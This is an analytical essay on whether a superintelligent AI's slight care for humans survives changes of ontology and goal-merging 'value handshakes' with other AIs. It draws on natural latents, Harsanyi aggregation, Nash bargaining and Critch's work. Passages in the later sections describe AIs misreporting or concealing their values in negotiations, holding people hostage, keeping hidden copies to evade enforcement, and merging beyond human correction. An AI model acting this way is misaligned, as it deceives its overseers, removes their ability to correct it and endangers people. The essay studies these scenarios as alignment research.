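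This can happen without a change of ontology, although a more detailed model of the brain would give the AI more ways to edit people. An AI that wanted only paperclips and human welfare would have no reason to make people predictable unless that helped it make paperclips. The danger therefore comes from other preferences about people. Training on human writing and conversation could plausibly produce several, such as a preference for people who approve of the AI or who talk in a certain way. Christiano argued that an AI with a jumble of preferences is more likely to be slightly kind, but such an AI is also more likely to have a stronger preference that interferes with the kindness.

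One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also take slight pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in arbitrary power. The commenter said they might even prefer death to what such an AI would do with humanity. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent enough to kill them for a trivial gain.

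### Rescuing a value

Yudkowsky's main proposal for such crises, in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, is that if something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value the new thing as it did the old. He imagines a species that wants the world to be warm and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that heat doesn't exist and despair, or they could conclude that this motion is heat and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

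One test is to ask what the agent would value if it had always known the truth and nobody had suggested that the truth was cause for alarm. For K, the answer is reassuring in easy cases. An AI that discovers that people consist of cells, or that cells consist of quantum fields, can go on valuing the same people.

A value is harder to carry over when one old concept covers several new things. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether the value applies to both peppers and fireplaces. A living person and a digital copy pose the same problem, because "human" used to imply both a body and a mind, and nobody had to say which mattered. It is also harder to carry over a value that has become tied to a false theory. If the species had come to think that warmth was valuable because heat was an invisible fluid, it would do better to return to its original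 feeling about warmth than to look for the most similar fluid.

Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone does not require an agent to rescue a value. A being that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that cared about moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. He appeals instead to the confused intuitions of someone who has not yet decided, especially the intuition that it is not very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

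That appeal does little to protect a weak value. An AI that failed to translate P would lose almost everything it wanted, so it would have a strong motive to find a translation. It would have much less motive to translate K, because it would keep nearly all of its utility function even without K. Yudkowsky also considers it lucky that humans cannot rewrite their own code, because people who decide in theory to give up a value still have the feelings behind it and can change their minds. A self-modifying AI that decided K referred to nothing could delete it, and would then have no feeling left to make it reconsider.

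### Concepts that different minds share

An AI would have less room to choose among translations if any good model of the world had to contain the concept "human". There is some evidence that minds tend to share concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) notes that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concepts. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognize. The paper examines when a shared concept is guaranteed.

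They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the two sets are related by means of a latent variable, something that it does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his could calculate hers. She can be sure of this exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

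- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ)·P(X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Measuring either half of the container reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one half give no further information about those in the other.

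Redundancy is sufficient for a translation because it means that each set of observations contains Λ. Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything the two sets have in common, including Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if she can calculate Λ from either set alone.

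The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, so seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the recorded answer. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

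If "human" is a natural latent over things that an AI predicts equally well before and after a change of ontology, the later version can still express it, however strange its new physics. A person's genome may come close to being a natural latent over their cells, since almost any two samples of the cells reveal the same genome. It is less clear that a person's preferences are a natural latent over their choices. They would be if the person's weekday and weekend choices pointed to the same preferences and had nothing else in common. But people choose differently when they are tired or when a question is worded differently, so the two sets of choices might point to different preferences.

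Natural latents do not always exist. The guarantee also requires the two agents to agree on their predictions and on how to divide up the observations. Even then, the guarantee covers only whether the later AI can express the concept, not whether it still cares about what the concept describes.

### The 2026 proof and what it leaves open

Some latent variables satisfy a looser version of these conditions. A commenter gave the example of a temperature that determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Either sign shows whether it is cold, which is a "deterministic" natural latent, but neither gives the exact temperature, which is a "stochastic" one. The difference matters for K because, according to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the deterministic kind is approximately unique. If "human" were of this kind, there would be essentially one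 translation, and P would have little to choose between.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter, deterministic one exists too, with a comparable error. A step in the proof turned out to be wrong. A year later, Lorell used AI models to produce a new proof, which a computer has checked. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and one of them showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.95.

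The theorem is more useful when the factor is small. If the looser concept has an error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees only that the stricter one's error is at most 0.96 bits, which for a yes-or-no question is barely better than tossing a coin. With a factor of two, the error would be at most 0.02 bits.

Even a very small error could leave out what matters most for K, because these errors are averages over the situations the AI expects. If one case in a thousand is doubtful, such as a digital copy or a heavily edited person, leaving every doubtful case completely undecided adds only 0.001 bits to the average error. But an AI looking for the easiest way to satisfy K will choose from those cases, and may then fill the world with them.

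Acting on the world can also destroy the conditions that made a concept natural. If someone puts an insulating wall across the container of gas and heats one side, the gas no longer has a single temperature. Similarly, human bodies and minds have always come together, so each has been a reliable sign of the other. If an AI can copy a mind without its body, or keep a body alive without its mind, the old concept of a human does not determine which of the two K should follow.

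## What happens to a weak value when AIs merge their goals

An AI might keep K, its slight care for humans, through every rewrite of itself and then meet AIs that don't care about humans at all. AIs that can edit their own goals can settle a conflict through a value handshake, in which they replace their separate utility functions with one merged function.

LessWrong's *values handshakes* explains the idea with a story by the essayist Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and an alien AI wants to fill it with thumbtacks. A war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might drive the loser to destroy everything. If both AIs can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, both can rewrite themselves to make paperclips and thumbtacks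 in a 60–40 mix. Merging has an advantage over dividing the universe between them, because a merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

### Trading, merging and checking

The idea goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post by Wei Dai (2008). Dai compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners of a merged company have to keep making sure its staff act in their interests.

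Dai thought AIs could avoid that burden too. They could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and assets. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will maximize the agreed function. Dai expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Alternatively, each AI could edit itself to adopt the common function, perhaps with a trusted third party verifying the edits.

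An AI that wants to keep K must also check that the new AI defines K correctly. The other AIs have no reason to help with this, but they also have little reason to sabotage the definition if ignoring people would gain them only a trillionth of all resources.

### Why the merged function is a weighted sum

The formal argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved his aggregation theorem in 1955. Mongin (1994) states it in one sentence. Suppose that each individual and the group judge gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The group's utility function must then have the form

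U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + b,

where the a's are weights and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the sum comes from. Its argument, applied here to two AIs, compares two coin tosses. The first toss decides whether both AIs' goals are satisfied or neither is. The second decides which AI's goal is satisfied. Each AI's goal has a 50 per cent chance of being satisfied in either toss, so both AIs are indifferent between the tosses, and the merged AI must be too. If satisfying neither goal scores zero for the merged AI, its score for satisfying both must equal the sum of its scores for satisfying each alone.

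Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger condition than Mongin. Their condition requires the group to prefer one option to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose that two plans produce the same numbers of paperclips and staples, but people die under one of them. The AI with K prefers the other plan and its partner is indifferent, so the merged AI must prefer that plan too. The AIs therefore cannot drop K from the merged function without violating the condition.

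But a small violation of such conditions might lose K. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if violations stay below a certain limit, the group's function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that limit. With a limit of one millionth, the merged function could differ from a weighted sum by as much as 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a K with a smaller weight than that could be missing altogether.

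### Putting two functions on one scale

The theorem does not specify the weights, and a weight means little until both utility functions are on the same scale. As Abram Demski explains in *Comparing Utilities* (2020), the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. An AI that multiplies its whole function by 1,000 makes the same choices, but its goals count 1,000 times as much when the two functions are added. K then counts for more relative to the other AI's goals, but not relative to P, the AI's own main goal.

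A simple remedy is to score each AI's worst attainable outcome as 0 and its best as 1. Stuart Armstrong objected to this in *Gains from trade* with the example of a galactic republic bargaining with a slug. The slug owns perhaps one leaf, yet this scale would give it a sizeable share of the galaxy's output. Armstrong proposed dividing each side's utility function by how much that side would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The slug could gain a galaxy and the republic only a leaf, so the republic's goals would dominate the sum.

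One commenter showed that Armstrong's method can give extreme results. If two sides value resources linearly, the one that starts with slightly more gets everything.

### How much a merger dilutes K

The following example is an illustration and comes from no published work. An AI with an ε of 10⁻⁶ merges with one that wants only staples. The two functions are already on a common scale, and the first AI gets 30 per cent of the weight. If Q measures staples, the merged function is

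0.3(1−10⁻⁶)P + (3 × 10⁻⁷)K + 0.7Q.

If P and Q rise in proportion to resources, the best alternative use of the resources people need is making staples, so the merged AI keeps people alive if 3 × 10⁻⁷ is greater than 0.7s. If s is 10⁻¹², K has over 400,000 times the weight it needs. If s is 10⁻⁶, K has less than half the weight it needs, and people die. With that s, the first AI would have been almost exactly at its break-even point even without a merger.

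The result also depends on whether the second AI has weak values of its own. In the table, each of these has a weight of 10⁻⁶ in the second AI's function.

| The second AI's attitude to people | K's weight after the merger | If s = 10⁻¹² | If s = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | They live | They die |
| Also cares about them | 10⁻⁶ | They live | They live |
| Indifferent, but cares slightly about whales | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | They live | They die |
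| Wants them to fare badly | −4 × 10⁻⁷ | They die | They die |

If every AI gives K the same weight, merging doesn't dilute it, however many AIs take part. AIs that learned from similar human writing might well share some care for people. But if one cares about living people and another about digital copies, they have two different weak values.

Weak values can coexist if each takes few resources. If a thousand AIs each brought a weak value that needed a trillionth of all resources, satisfying all of them would take only a billionth. Some weak values could still conflict. If the second AI wanted Earth to be a wilderness without people, its wish would have more weight than K. The merged AI might then move people elsewhere, as long as this took less than about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of its resources.

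Opposition is much worse for people than indifference. In the last row, the merged AI would let people die even if keeping them alive took no resources. If K also covers fates worse than death, the AI would give up some resources to bring them about.

Repeated mergers could dilute K further. If the AI merges 30 times with equally powerful partners that don't care about people, and each merger halves K's weight, that weight falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too little even if s is 10⁻¹².

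### Why a fixed sum may be unacceptable

The merged AI in this example makes no paperclips. A unit of resources adds 0.7 to its utility if made into staples but only about 0.3 if made into paperclips, so it turns everything that people don't need into staples. The first AI's goals carry 30 per cent of the weight in the merger, but it gets only K, which is worth a millionth to it. It would refuse this deal if it could do better by fighting.

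Dai noticed a similar problem within two months of the first post. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to be paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent to be staples. Neither values anything less. A merged AI that maximized the sum of their utility functions would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might agree to let a coin toss choose the goal, but an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

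They could toss the coin before they merge. In the earlier example, the toss might give the new AI a 30 per cent chance of maximizing the paperclip AI's function and a 70 per cent chance of maximizing the staple AI's. People would then have only a 30 per cent chance of survival.

Both AIs can do better than that lottery. If the staple AI agrees to spare people if it wins, and s is 10⁻¹², its expected loss is 7 × 10⁻¹³, while the paperclip AI's expected gain is 7 × 10⁻⁷. If the paperclip AI gives the staple AI an extra one-in-a-billion chance of winning in return, both AIs are better off and people are certain to live.

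### Nash bargaining over people

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. Each side has a fallback, which is what it expects if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the fallbacks. Multiplying one side's function by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000 and leaves the best deal unchanged, so the AIs don't need a common scale. Demski lists this among the axioms from which Nash derived the solution. The others are that no alternative deal is better for one side without being worse for the other, that removing unchosen options changes nothing, and that the order of the bargainers doesn't matter.

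To apply this to K, suppose the fallback is a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources and kill everyone, and that the paperclip AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning it. As before, ε is 10⁻⁶ and s is 10⁻¹². These numbers are again illustrative.

| Outcome | Share for paperclips | Share for staples | Share for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 27% | 63% | 0 |
| Nash bargain if neither AI cared about people | 32% | 68% | 0 |
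| Nash bargain with K | 32% minus 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 68% plus 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² |

The paperclip AI values people's survival at a millionth of all resources, and sparing them takes only a trillionth. The two AIs split the difference between these amounts equally, so the staple AI gets almost half a millionth of all resources extra for agreeing to spare people. It is therefore better off than if its partner had cared only about paperclips.

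Under such a bargain, people survive whenever ε/(1−ε) is greater than s, the same condition as for an AI that doesn't have to share power. As long as the first AI gets some paperclips, it can give up a few of them for people at the same rate as it would alone. If s were 5 × 10⁻⁷, for example, people would die under the fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7 but survive under the Nash bargain.

Bargaining can overcome some opposition. If the staple AI disliked people with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, K would have a weight of −5 × 10⁻⁸ in the fixed sum. In a bargain, the paperclip AI could still compensate the staple AI and be better off. It could not do so if both AIs' weights were a millionth. The staple AI might also gain by threatening people, which would make them hostages as in the earlier example.

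The Nash solution is compatible with the weighted sum. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. In the weighted sum for the Nash bargain above, P and Q have nearly equal weights of about a half, and K has about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The merged AI is then indifferent between paperclips and staples, so it needs a separate instruction about how to divide resources between them. Critch suggested that the parties could instead alter their functions very slightly so that one particular division is best. Armstrong calls the Nash solution a collective normalization in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, because the scale it gives each function can depend on the others.

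So K's diluted weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is a poor guide to what would happen in a real negotiation. The paperclip AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, so it would not accept a summed goal that gives it no paperclips.

### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch pointed out in an interview with Filan (2020) that the theorem does not state this assumption explicitly.

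Dai had already given an example in which different beliefs block a merger. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Opening the safe is worth 3 to each AI, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if kept. Each AI would try its own guess, expecting 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 1.35 from trying either one, so it would keep the dollar. Both AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

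Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal machine must do instead. In the example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can give them both an expected 27.

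Under Critch's Theorem 8, the machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's original weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. Weight therefore shifts towards whichever party predicted better. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

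K's weight rises and falls with the weight of the AI that brought it into the merger. Suppose the paperclip AI starts with a weight of 0.3 and an ε of 10⁻⁶. The merged AI then observes something that the paperclip AI had given a probability of 1 per cent and the staple AI 99 per cent. K's weight falls from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁹. After three such observations it is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, low enough that people die even if s is only 10⁻¹². If the paperclip AI had been the better predictor, K's weight would have risen towards a millionth.

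The surprises could be about geology or distant stars and have nothing to do with people. The paperclip AI accepts the risk because it estimates the chance of three such surprises at only one in a million.

Critch and Russell (2017) noted in *Servant of Many Masters*, a later version of the work, that such agreements may fail if a party refuses to uphold them after losing its bets. A full merger removes this problem, but it also leaves no separate AI with K to object. Critch told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires and is not a recommendation, because the process can lead to many bad outcomes.

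AIs that pool their evidence before merging might disagree less and so keep their weights more stable. But Critch expects a party with useful information to want something in return, such as a larger weight. If the AI that had K gave up weight to get the information, K would be diluted.

### Simplifying or exaggerating before a merger

Each AI could try to get a better deal by misreporting its goals. Demski describes how this could happen if the merger puts every AI's utility function on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI with one strong preference and one weaker one may do best to leave out the weaker one, since reporting it might lead the group to settle for an outcome the AI finds merely acceptable. In the extreme case, the AI reports a 1 for every outcome above some threshold and a 0 for all others.

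That would eliminate K, as a small example of four outcomes shows:

| Outcome | True utility | Exaggerated report |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, people alive | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclips, people dead | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Staples, people alive | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Staples, people dead | 0 | 0 |

The AI would accept this loss if the exaggeration raised its chance of getting paperclips by more than about a millionth. Demski adds that if an AI can't misreport its preferences, it has an incentive to modify itself to actually hold the extreme ones. Misreporting and self-modification are equally bad for people, because the merged AI acts on the function the AI reported.

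Another method scales each function so that the variance of its scores, a measure of their spread, equals one. Exaggerated preferences have a larger variance, so the method shrinks them. Demski reports that this removes the incentive to exaggerate if everyone agrees on how likely the outcomes are, but that a voting expert warned strongly against relying on the method. K adds so little to the variance that the AI would not noticeably gain or lose by keeping K in its report.

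Nash bargaining creates a different incentive, which is to misrepresent values. The paperclip AI gives up half a millionth of all resources for people because the staple AI knows it values them at a millionth. If the paperclip AI could conceal K and claim Earth as ordinary territory, it might give up only what the planet itself is worth. But if it concealed K too well, the two AIs might agree to use Earth for staples. The staple AI could also pretend to dislike people to get more resources in exchange.

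Armstrong proved a general result about such lies in *Lying in negotiations* (2014). Under any bargaining method, a dishonest party that knows an honest party's utility function can get any outcome the method would produce between the honest party and some possible partner, by claiming to be that partner. The only methods that seemed safe to Armstrong were versions of choosing one party at random to decide everything, which leave little to gain from cooperation.

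One defence is to inspect the other party's code and history. But if the weight an AI gives people is only a millionth, an inspection accurate to one part in ten thousand could confirm that the AI wants staples and still miss whether it cares about people or dislikes them.

### Whether AIs would merge at all

Many AI systems may have no separate utility function to merge, because a trained network can hold its values and skills in the same parameters. Two such networks might still merge their goals if they could isolate the parts that score outcomes and average the scores, or if they jointly trained a successor to pursue a compromise. That training might fail to pass on K, as it might with any new successor.

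Enforcement is also uncertain. An AI that can copy itself could hand over its known assets and keep a hidden copy with its old goals. Dai noted that the method that relies on a trusted third party fails when only two groups are left. An AI that is much stronger than its rivals may have no reason to merge with any of them.

If mergers do happen, people may lose the protection of shared laws, which doesn't depend on K. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans among far more capable robots to retirees, who have few skills to offer and depend on a law-abiding country. He hoped that robots would keep peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs with merged goals would not need laws to keep peace among themselves.

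Dai also argued that an AI people can shut down or correct could not merge with one they can't. If merging gives a large competitive advantage, the AIs that stay under human control may lose out. Any care for people in the merged function would then have to come from AIs that people could no longer correct.

AIs that never merge could still trade. If the paperclip AI controlled a third of the universe and its rival controlled the region around Earth, the paperclip AI could offer the rival anything between a trillionth and a millionth of all resources to keep people safe, and both would be better off if the rival kept its word.
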